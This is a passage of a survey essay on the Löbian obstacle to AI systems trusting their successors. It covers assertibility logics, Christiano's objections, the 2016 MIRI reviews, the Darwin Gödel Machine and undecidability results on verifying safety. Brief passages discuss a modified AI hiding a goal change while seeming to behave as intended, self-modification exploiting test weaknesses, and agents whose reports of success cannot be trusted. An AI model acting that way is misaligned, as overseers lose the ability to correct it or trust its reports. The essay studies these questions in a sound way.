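- φ → △φ, which Weaver calls capture.
- △(φ → ψ) → (△φ → △ψ).
- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both are, "φ or ψ" exactly when at least one is, and "φ(n) for every n" exactly when every φ(n) is.

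Weaver leaves out the rule △φ → φ, called release. The rule is suspect, in Weaver's view, because accepting it means trusting all justifications at once, including any that depend on release itself. For statements about assertibility, Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

A liar sentence shows why both release and excluded middle must be dropped. Let D be equivalent to ¬△D. If D held, capture would give △D, which contradicts D, so D is false. With release, △D would imply D, so △D would be false too. But D states that △D is false, so D would be true, a contradiction. Even without release, excluded middle would let the theory prove that a contradiction is assertible.

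△ satisfies P1, P2 and P3, so Löb's theorem holds for it as well. Weaver replaces line 8 of the argument, the step from "φ is provable" to φ, with □φ → △φ. The theory proves this as a single sentence that quantifies over all φ. It has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible, and by capture that axiom is assertible too. The rules of proof preserve assertibility, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is assertible. ZF proves the soundness of PA by the same kind of induction, with truth in N in place of assertibility.

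The machine then follows one extra rule: if φ licenses an action, so does △φ. When it learns that φ is provable, it infers △φ and acts. If it knows that every φ(n) is provable, it infers that every φ(n) is assertible, and therefore that "φ(n) for every n" is assertible. It can also infer △φ from "φ or □φ", because △φ follows in either case.

Weaver proves that if the axioms of T are true, this rule does not license everything, unlike the failed standard ψ in the 2013 draft. The theory then never proves △φ for a false statement φ of arithmetic, even with many △s in front. The consistency of T is not enough. If T is Solovay's example, PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the rule permits the machine to do anything.

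However, the machine cannot prove that its rule is reliable. All its axioms about △ would also hold if every sentence were assertible, so it cannot even prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. As with parametric polymorphism, the designers can see from outside the system that the rule is good, but the machine acts without having concluded that φ is true.

### Why action is harder to delegate than thought

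So far the machine has judged one conclusion at a time and acted on it itself. A parent that lets its successor act has to establish that every judgement the successor might make is correct, and Weaver's extra rule does not let it do this.

Let X be the statement that the parent builds the successor. To build it, the parent needs a proof of X → G, or at least of △(X → G). It can reason as follows:

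1. If X, the successor will perform some action b for which it has a proof of do(b) → G. (The parent must know that the successor will act, or count a failed search as an acceptable outcome.)
2. Whatever has a proof is assertible, so do(b) → G is assertible. By capture, so is do(b).
3. Therefore, if X, then G is assertible.

This is X → △G, where the △ applies only to G. The parent needs the △ outside the whole conditional, but no rule allows the parent to move it there.

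The designers could relax the standard and let the parent act on X → △G. But if the successor uses the relaxed standard too, the parent can show only X → △△G. Each successor must therefore be allowed one fewer △ than its parent. A parent that may act on ten can build a successor that may act on nine, so the chain shrinks as it did in 2013.

Weaver offers two ways around this. One is to forbid the successor to act and to use it only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The other is to introduce numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with axioms that make each one 1 larger than the next. Agent i acts when it has a proof that its action makes G assertible to degree κᵢ, meaning with κᵢ △s in front of G. The number of △s falls by one in each generation but never reaches zero.

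Ordinary numbers can't form such a sequence, because they would eventually reach 0. But any finite set of the axioms holds for ordinary numbers, so if T is consistent, adding all the axioms creates no contradiction. Parametric polymorphism also relies on an unspecified κ, but there the passage of time restores the lost step, while nothing in the world makes up for it here. Weaver assumes without proof that the earlier theorems carry over to this theory, and thinks something nonstandard is probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

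### Soundness as a belief about the logic

A 2021 forum post argues that there is no obstacle to remove. It accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 draft but disputes their relevance. An agent that reasons in T cannot prove that its own conclusions hold in the world, but it acts on them anyway. Whether they hold depends on what the symbols of T refer to, which no proof in T can settle. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason without logical error and still be wrong about some games. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no logical argument shows that the future will resemble the past.

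On this view, every agent already relies on an unproved belief that its logic is sound, and should revise the logic or its interpretation when experience contradicts that belief. The belief applies to any proof in T, whoever finds it. So the post does not require the parent to prove line 3 of the 2013 derivation, the step from "provable" to "true".

A commenter asked what an agent with such a belief would do differently. If the belief affects its decisions, the agent in effect reasons in a stronger theory, T plus the statement that T is sound. That theory can prove that T is sound but can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can trust only successors that lack the belief. If the belief doesn't affect its decisions, the agent behaves just as it did in 2013.

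The author replied that the successor doesn't need the belief. Parent and successor could both reason in the stronger theory but accept only proofs in T, so the successor's other opinions would not matter as long as its proofs were valid. The author also thought that a definition of trust must be wrong if it implies an agent does not trust itself.

The commenter took trusting a successor to mean being willing to give it critical tasks. A successor that may use only T is weaker than its parent, and a parent that may use only T to decide how to act cannot approve it. The author saw whether a successor will act on its reasoning in a way the parent approves of as a separate problem, but the commenter thought any solution had to address it.

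Under Weaver's distinction, the proposal works for an assistant that only supplies proofs. A successor that builds its own agents needs grounds for approving them, which T does not supply. The successor could have a rule that any agent is acceptable if it acts on proofs in T, but this is the split criterion from the 2013 draft, under which agents never conclude that their successors will serve the goal.

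A later reader suggested putting the successor inside a verifier that checks each of its proofs. This works while the parent does the checking, but a verifier that runs without the parent is itself a successor that acts on proofs in T, so the same obstacle applies to it.

The commenter later admitted that they had insisted on a definition of trust that made the obstacle inevitable, and noted that the 2013 draft had called it only an apparent obstacle. The author planned a more formal treatment, but the exchange produced no new agent design.

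### Knowledge and belief without introspection

Ahrenbach finds the same problem in logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe rational agents. In these logics, Kφ means that an agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ. The usual systems contain counterparts of P1 and P2. Many also contain a counterpart of P3 called positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and likewise for belief. Löb's theorem then follows if the agent can consider sentences like Löb's L.

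S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has the truth axiom Kφ → φ, and by P1 the agent knows every instance of this axiom. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every φ. S5 derives positive introspection from the truth axiom and negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't. Jaakko Hintikka's S4 assumes positive introspection instead of negative introspection and leads to the same result.

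Instead of a truth axiom, KD45, a standard logic of belief, has the weaker principle that an agent does not believe contradictions, ¬B⊥. Having this principle corresponds to a theory proving its own consistency, so the logic is inconsistent.

Ahrenbach's repair removes two axioms from a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief and also fails. The two axioms are negative introspection for knowledge (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ) and "conscious belief" (Bφ → KBφ). Without them, positive introspection no longer follows for either knowledge or belief. The repair keeps the other axioms, including the truth axiom and the counterparts of P1 and P2, and adds Reasonable Belief, which says that if an agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker version, Supported Belief, requires only that the agent does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects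 the stronger axiom that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because this would bring positive introspection back.

The change blocks line 6 of Löb's argument, □L → □□L, but the logic of knowledge is still inconsistent, because the truth axiom and P1 already yield a contradiction from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". The same argument ruled out the soundness schema for Rosser's version of the box. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for reflective agents must allow such self-referential sentences, but checks only whether Löb's theorem is derivable.

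The argument does not affect the logic of belief, which has no truth axiom. But a parent needs the truth axiom, the part of the logic that fails, to infer φ from "my successor knows φ". A proof-based agent also cannot give up positive introspection, because PA proves P3 about its own proofs. Willard had to weaken arithmetic to avoid that.

Ahrenbach considers the opposite course, keeping Löb's theorem and giving up the truth axiom, but thinks it would need a robust philosophical defence. Löb's theorem is also useful for some purposes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would then lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem they do.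 Andrew Critch extended this result to programs that search only proofs of limited length. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with a Löb-safe logic would also cooperate.

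## 2014 to 2026: the dispute over whether the obstacle matters for real AI systems

Paul Christiano worked on several of the workarounds but doubted that the problem they addressed was especially important for AI safety. His reasons are in the essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the wiki Arbital.

### An agent that estimates well

Christiano considers an agent that shares its designers' values and is as good as they are at estimating any quantity, empirical or mathematical. When the agent considers an action that would create another agent, the value of that outcome is one more quantity to estimate. If its estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will value the successor correctly and needs no special principle for approving it. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI. If they don't, they can leave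 it to that AI, which will be as good as people at judging whether a design is reliable.

This argument assumes the ability that the Löbian obstacle puts in doubt. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic is not good at judging a successor like itself. But people seem to have this ability, and Christiano argues that they trust their own reasoning because they have seen it work, not because of an axiom. They trust a wise colleague in much the same way, and new evidence can override that trust. Suppose an agent learns that it gives a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability of less than 50 per cent". It can see that the sentence is true, so it changes its mind. The soundness schema allows no such exceptions, since it lets the agent infer "true" from "provable" whatever else the agent knows.

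Another worry is that the first machine's standards of reasoning might become permanent. If its designers leave out some pattern of reasoning that people accept, the machine may treat that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He admits that nobody yet understands how a reasoner learns that a source is trustworthy, but he considers this a separate question that needs different techniques.

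Later work on probability supports part of this view. A logical inductor comes to rely on its own later probabilities without any axiom of self-trust. But the extension from trusting beliefs to trusting actions is still incomplete, because *Understanding Trust* had to assume that an agent expects its future choices to turn out as well as the best plan it can now name.

### Ten modifications or a billion

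In a forum discussion from the time of the first workarounds, a researcher working on the obstacle explained why ordinary reasoning might not be enough. The researcher's example was a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent without changing its values. It goes through billions of modifications, most of them small, and checks each one with careful human reasoning. The researcher expected that the simulation would either make a mistake that changed its values or stopped it working, or realise that it could not be confident enough and give up most of the modifications. Formal proof was the only method the researcher knew of that could supply the necessary confidence. The argument implies only that human reasoning is too unreliable for this job, not that it runs into Löb's theorem.

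The acceptable risk per modification depends on how many modifications there are. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, each of a billion independent modifications can have only about a one-in-100-billion chance of going wrong, while each of ten can have about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Christiano thinks the number of improvements that risk catastrophe is in the tens, because mistakes are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI, and a few improvements after that make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13. Designers can also save up small changes and release them together, which by the essay's estimate slows progress by less than a quarter. They can then test the whole package. Because related changes tend to fail together, its risk is lower than it would be if they failed independently.

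The older version can also monitor the new one. The most worrying mistake would change a program's goals and give it a reason to hide the change, while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. Christiano considers such a mistake much rarer than an ordinary bug because nobody is trying to introduce it. This is less reassuring if an automated process proposes the changes and can learn what the tests reward, since it may find weaknesses in the tests without anyone intending it to.

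### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review three MIRI papers anonymously. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in higher-order logic (HOL). Soares published extracts from the reviews with replies.

One adviser shared Christiano's scepticism but thought people could legitimately disagree, because proof is a powerful tool and nobody knew how to apply it to systems that reason about themselves. The adviser expected the difficulty to disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. The adviser also doubted that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them.

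Another adviser expected agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped. This adviser also thought designers could get around the obstacle more easily, either by adding enough reflection principles for any finite number of successors or by letting an agent improve separate modules as long as each kept some fairly weak property.

An outside reviewer pointed out that the HOL paper used self-updating programs as motivation but did not apply its method to one, or to any other verification problem of independent interest. The method might fail on a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict, a concern supported by the software's later trouble with the size of its proofs in Botworld.

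Soares agreed with much of this. He said that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people do manage to trust themselves most of the time. He added that MIRI had never aimed to build AI systems out of theorem provers, and would switch from logic to better tools as they became available.

Soares replied to the point about heuristics by saying that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates something that would not work. Self-reference also causes trouble outside logic, so designers need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

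There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond logic. Fallenstein had shown that agents with Christiano's self-describing probabilities can also put off pressing a button forever. But whether a heuristic faces the Löbian obstacle depends on what it approximates. An agent that learns from experience how far to trust itself is closer to a logical inductor than to an agent that acts only on proofs. Soares cited the forthcoming work on logical induction as progress, so the reply is a better argument for studying self-reference than for studying the obstacle in its original form.

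Soares also rejected the two easier workarounds. MIRI's researchers had tried a modular approach and found that it did not help. Adding a finite number of reflection principles, he argued, would only treat a symptom. Nobody planned to run agents that reason in arithmetic, so choosing a large enough number would not solve the researchers' problem. They were asking how to design a safe system with unlimited computing power, and they took the failure of their best models of reasoning as a sign that something more basic was missing.

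According to Soares, the remaining disagreement was mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. Nothing about Löb's theorem would settle either question. One researcher who was still working on tiling later lost interest in the Löbian approach altogether, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed less suspicious solutions.

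### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Systems that rewrite their own code now exist, and the best-known ones test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a programming agent that keeps the Gödel machine's aim but drops its requirement of proof, which they consider impossible to meet in practice. Even a tool for running tests, for example, may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

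The system starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks.
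4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents improve the tools and procedures around the language model but leave the model itself unchanged. For instance, they edit files more precisely, or make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks tried from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The Polyglot figures are for the whole benchmark, but to save money Zhang and colleagues tested agents on only parts of SWE-bench, with up to 200 tasks for the most promising agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

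They also ran the system with parts of it removed. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further ones. Without the archive, one bad modification held back everything after it. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two drops in score, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

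The gains carried over to a newer language model and a different benchmark, so they were not just a matter of fitting the tests. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored higher, reaching 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a different language model, so self-modification may account for only part of the difference.

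### What tests cannot establish about later successors

The Löbian obstacle does not arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the system builds and tests each successor, so no agent has to draw conclusions about its successor's reasoning. But a test gives direct evidence only about how the tested agent performs on those tasks, not about the agents it will build. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a programming task. Even if this is true, later agents may not keep properties that the tests leave out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests do not cover safety, the process could amplify misalignment over generations, although they found no harmful behaviour in their own runs.

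A later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to take descendants into account. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent and all its descendants are. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on agents that do not exist yet, which a proof-based parent does not know about either, and the system can only estimate it from the agents it has already built.

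In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the part that chooses parents and maintains the archive is also fixed, so no agent can replace the process that judges it. One participant in a later forum exchange thought research should accept a fixed level like this, since the rest of the system could still become very powerful. The researcher who had lost interest in Löb's theorem disagreed, arguing that if designers do not understand the algorithm a system has learned, they cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

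Even without such agents, a series of successful tests can make a system worse. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and a time limit, and the first version of a program solves all six, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

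| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The test score rises at every step while the number of tasks the program can solve falls by half. No one is trying to cheat on the test, and the program does not refer to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the new limit exceeded the delay.

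An update rule that requires a proof of improvement in a sound theory would reject all three updates. It would also reject infinitely many good ones, because showing that a new program is better can require proving that the old one would run forever without an answer. No sound theory whose axioms a machine can list proves every true statement of that kind.

### Proofs written by AI agents

The work required to write formal proofs used to be a strong argument for relying on tests instead. In 2013 people still had to guide theorem provers through any large proof. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of its Claude agents had written the proof in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

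The proof, written for the Lean theorem prover, has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise offered encouragement and occasional comments about priorities. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they used a platform that showed which theorems depended on which. They usually checked that a statement was true as written before trying to prove it.

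AI agents also write proofs about software. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language and proved five compiler optimisations correct in a weekend. When the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of the smart-contract language Move, Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight, according to Lean (2026).

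The work that formal proof requires is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2016, but two other difficulties remain. The first is that nobody has a formal statement, like the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, of what it means for a change to an AI system to be good for the world. The second is that Löb's theorem applies however quickly an agent finds proofs. Faster agents could perhaps finish the Botworld project, but its designers would still have to assume one more large cardinal for each further update they wanted to cover.

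An agent that acts on checked proofs also has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a false proof. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both versions could show that an empty text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and affected only proofs that also relied on Lean's compiler. Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and two independent checkers accepted it. But an agent that trusted every proof Lean accepted could have approved any successor.

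Some projects use a prover to check a program that could replace it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2026) presents a version of Lean's checker written in Lean, with a proof in Lean that parts of it are correct. The project is meant to help justify future changes to the kernel, and it has uncovered one soundness bug. As with Milawa, Löb's theorem does not prevent Lean from proving that a new checker follows the existing rules.

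*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites the tools and procedures it uses to prove theorems. A fixed, trusted copy of Lean checks each proof, because the agent cannot be relied on to report its own success. The agent never has to approve a new version of this checker, so it does not need to establish that its own logic is sound.

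### What no algorithm can decide

Two results from 2026 concern a more ambitious checker that could judge any modification to any program. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that must accept every real improvement and nothing else. A program can defeat this gate by running it on itself, then performing badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate make random choices does not help if its error rate must stay below a third. Judging programs only by what they do within a time limit does help, because the gate takes longer than the limit to run, so no program can run it and finish in time.

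Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that, under two assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a given modification changes its status as safe or unsafe. Safety here can be any property of a program's behaviour, and the modification follows a fixed rule whose effect on a program depends only on that behaviour. The first assumption is that a program that never gives an answer counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the modification. The second is that the modification makes at least one safe program unsafe.

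The proof uses the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x eventually stops when it runs on its own code. For any x, we can build a program h that first runs x on its own code and then, if x stops, behaves like q.

1. If x stops, h behaves like q, so it is safe now and unsafe after the modification. Its status changes.
2. If x never stops, h never gives an answer, so it is unsafe both before and after. Its status stays the same.
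3. An algorithm that could always tell whether the status changes would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after being modified. This does not follow, because the difficulty in the proof is in finding out whether h is safe to begin with. In one of the paper's own examples, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification removes all its answers except the one to input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct for every program known to be safe.

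The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 1 to input 0, and the modified program gives this answer only after the old program has answered input 1. A program known to be safe then stays safe only if it eventually answers input 1, and deciding whether it will is the halting problem again. So no algorithm can decide for every rule and every program whether the program will stay safe, even if each program is known to be safe now.

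The paper also argues that no one can certify a system's continued safety until its behaviour has stopped changing. This claim is too strong, because a problem that no algorithm solves in every case can still have many easy cases, and a designer may be able to prove that one particular system will stay safe through a long series of changes.

A critic with experience in program verification had already made this point about self-modifying agents in the forum discussion about the simulated brain. An agent chooses what to turn itself into, so it can restrict itself to programs it understands. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and record that one group may lead to another if any state in the first can lead to a state in the second. It could then check the new program by checking a finite diagram of these groups. Such methods already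 worked for fairly complex software. An agent that used them would have to reject some safe programs, but the critic did not think this would limit it much.

The researcher on the other side replied that the work on the obstacle had never been about undecidability. The Löbian obstacle first arises in the obvious design, an agent that demands a proof of safety for each modification. Such an agent cannot avoid the obstacle by analyzing a successor in detail if that successor is the millionth in the line and the 999,999th designed it on principles that the first agent would not understand.

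An agent that restricts itself to programs it can analyse avoids the undecidability results, but it gives up the Vingean principle that a parent need not predict what its successor will do. If Christiano is right that there will be only tens of important modifications, this loss may matter little, because each parent could study and test a successor not much cleverer than itself. If there are a million modifications, or if one makes the successor far cleverer than its parent, the parent again has to rely on reasoning it cannot check.

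## Whether the repairs are progressive by Lakatos's standard for research programmes

Researchers can repair a theory for decades without making progress, and Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell when this is happening. He objected to Karl Popper's view that scientists should give up a theory once an observation refutes it, because good scientists often keep such theories. Astronomers knew for some 85 years that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory but kept using it. In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he therefore proposed judging whole series of theories, which he called research programmes.

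A research programme has a hard core, a few claims that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of further assumptions, such as the number of planets and their masses, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, the members change the belt, guided by a positive heuristic, a set of hints about what to build next.

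Newton began with a model of one point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, and later he replaced the points with balls. Theoretical difficulties, not observations, led to these changes, and Lakatos thinks Newton must have known the early models were false. By this standard, the fact that nobody expected real agents to be theorem provers is no objection to MIRI's models.

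Lakatos calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true, even if only intermittently. A series that fails either test is degenerating.

Lakatos also distinguishes three ways in which a change can be ad hoc. It may predict nothing new, or it may make new predictions, none of which succeeds. A change can also be ad hoc when some of its new predictions succeed, if nothing in the programme's heuristic suggested it. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, the formula for the light emitted by certain molecules did not match the measurements. Bohr's followers made an ad hoc change by replacing the term m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the measurements but had no other justification.

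### Novelty without experiments

Whether the repairs are progressive depends on what counts as a new fact. *On Novel Facts* describes Lakatos's original requirement as very strong, because a fact had to be both unknown and improbable given accepted knowledge. Lakatos then softened it by also counting old facts that a programme explains in a new way.

Elie Zahar proposed a clearer rule in 1973, under which a known fact counts as novel if no rival programme predicts it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Most physicists thought that explaining Mercury's orbit counted in favour of Einstein's general theory of relativity. Lakatos's original test ruled this out because astronomers had known about the orbit for decades, but Zahar's rule allows it because Einstein had been working on other problems. John Worrall later defended a similar rule, by which a fact cannot support a theory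 if somebody used that fact to build it.

These tests were made for empirical science and do not fit the Löbian workarounds without modification. For example, the theorem that T_κ is sound for every value of κ predicts no observation.

Lakatos once judged a programme that made no empirical predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), his target was Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partially confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap kept solving problems, but more and more of them arose from his own earlier solutions. *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978) therefore defines progressive and degenerating shifts by the problems researchers solve. A shift is progressive if they end up solving a more interesting problem than the one they started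 with, and degenerating if the new problem is less interesting. In the extreme case of degeneration, they solve only problems of their own making.

Whether a result is interesting is partly a matter of taste, but Zahar's rule helps make the test firmer. A reasonable substitute in mathematics is to say that a repair has excess content if it settles a question it was not designed to settle. Someone must also have had a separate reason to ask that question, because every new theorem settles many questions that nobody cares about. Confirmation needs a substitute too, since a valid proof leaves no prediction to check. The nearest equivalent is later use of the result by people who want it for something else.

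### The programme in its own documents

MIRI never published a list of claims it refused to give up, but two can be reconstructed from Soares's comments on the 2016 reviews. The first is that making smarter-than-human AI sufficiently safe requires a principled understanding of how it reasons. The second is that this understanding must cover reasoning about reasoners, including the agent itself. Peano arithmetic, higher-order logic, κ and the large cardinals all belong to the protective belt, as does logic as a whole, which Soares describes as the main tool mathematics happens to have for handling claims like "this program outputs 7".

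In a note on method written before the reviews and included in an appendix to the comments, Yudkowsky describes what amounts to a positive heuristic with three stages. Researchers first notice that a vague wish hides an open problem, then solve the problem for a machine with unlimited computing power, and much later look for a version that works with whatever machine learning is then in use. His example is an off switch. People joke that holding it might be dangerous, but few notice that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to whether someone presses it. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such an agent failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counts it as a lot of progress because anyone who has seen it fail knows to avoid the same mistake.

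Nearly any instructive failure is a step forward by this generous standard. The note also contains a stricter standard. Yudkowsky expects that the ideas that end up in a safe AI will have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that wherever MIRI's current solution looks hard, its researchers are "flailing around". Model polymorphism does badly by this standard because it needs nested inaccessible cardinals and about 2,800 lines of code and proof script. Logical induction does better because its central idea, that no efficient trader can exploit the prices, fits into a sentence, although its proofs are long.

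According to Soares, MIRI's researchers apply the same heuristic by starting from ideals such as Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that no computer can run, and working towards practical algorithms. When a reviewer complained that one of their algorithms was hopelessly slow, Soares replied that its doubly exponential running time mainly meant that it was computable, which was progress.

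Another appendix contains written predictions about reviewers' reactions, though predictions about the mathematics would have been ideal evidence by Lakatos's standard. Soares gave a 10 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would rate the paper on higher-order logic (HOL) "good", 65 per cent for "meh" and 25 per cent for "bad". For the Open Philanthropy Project's own advisers, he put the chance of "good" at 50 per cent for progress on MIRI's agenda, but only 15 per cent for importance to AI risk. He also expected a few people to think the paper attempted something Gödel had shown to be impossible.

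Soares wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him. An outside reviewer then found several gaps in the proof of a key lemma in a different paper, but suspected they could be filled. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications. The forecasts show that Soares understood how outsiders saw the work. None of them concerns what a repair would prove, so they can't count for or against the programme.

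### The repairs in order

| Repair | Problem removed | Cost added | Unplanned result | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T+100, T+99, … | A parent can approve a successor | Each theory is weaker than the last | None | Comparison with later repairs |
| Herreshoff's chain | The chain never ends | Every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent | The procrastination paradox | Fallenstein's sound chain |
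| Parametric polymorphism | All agents share one theory | The goal has to mention κ | No endless delay | Model polymorphism |
| Fallenstein's sound chain | The theories prove only truths | Trust covers only Π1 statements | None | The agents of 2014 |
| Weaver's assertibility | A machine can act on learning that a proof exists | A parent still cannot approve a successor without nonstandard numbers | None | None known |
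| Christiano's self-describing probability | An agent can state its own probabilities | A margin of error, and certainty about falsehoods | Reflective oracles | Game theory |
| Model polymorphism | The scheme works in a real theorem prover | One more cardinal for each update | None | An unfinished agent |
| Logical induction | A computer can assign the probabilities | Guarantees hold only in the limit | The self-trust theorem | Attempts to prove tiling |
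| The 2025 theorem on updateless agents | Trust extends to actions | Faith in Joint Argmax | None so far | Demski's work on communication |

Parametric polymorphism gets credit for preventing endless delay because Fallenstein had the idea in 2012, before Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox in 2013, so it was not designed to prevent that failure. The credit is modest because the design also rules out sensible delays.

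Fallenstein's sound chain gets no credit by Lakatos's standard, even though it is probably the most elegant of the repairs. It did what he and Christiano wanted it to do, and logicians had found chains of that kind decades before. Weaver's paper settled an open question by proving that no theory of the usual kind can meet the 2013 requirement of coherent quantified belief. The proof is to Weaver's credit, but it does not use assertibility, so it doesn't count as progress for his repair.

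Starting the first chain at a higher ordinal, such as T+(ω + ω), is plainly ad hoc because it lengthens the chain without yielding any new knowledge.

### Three results that nobody built in

The best evidence of progress from the work on proofs is the procrastination paradox. Until 2013 every repair had tried to give agents more trust. The paradox showed that agents could have too much trust, and that the Löbian obstacle keeps an agent that uses ZFC from putting off its task forever. The paradox later appeared in Christiano's logic, which has no proofs of the relevant kind. The paradox's button example also yields the limit on chains of Π3-sound theories that Pakhomov and Walsh published in 2018.

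The paradox concerns when an agent may leave something to its later self, and any agent with an unlimited future has to decide that. It therefore seems mistaken to object, in the spirit of Lakatos on Carnap, that MIRI created the problem itself because only Herreshoff's odd theories had it.

The self-trust theorem has a different history. In April 2016 MIRI published two papers on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. One paper's method respects logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other get probabilities that add up to at most 1. The other's method learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, for example, it should assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 5 and being 3. A reviewer of the paper on logical relations was not very impressed. Soares agreed, and did not find either paper compelling on its own. He was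 interested in the fact that the simplest ways of meeting the two aims did not fit together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

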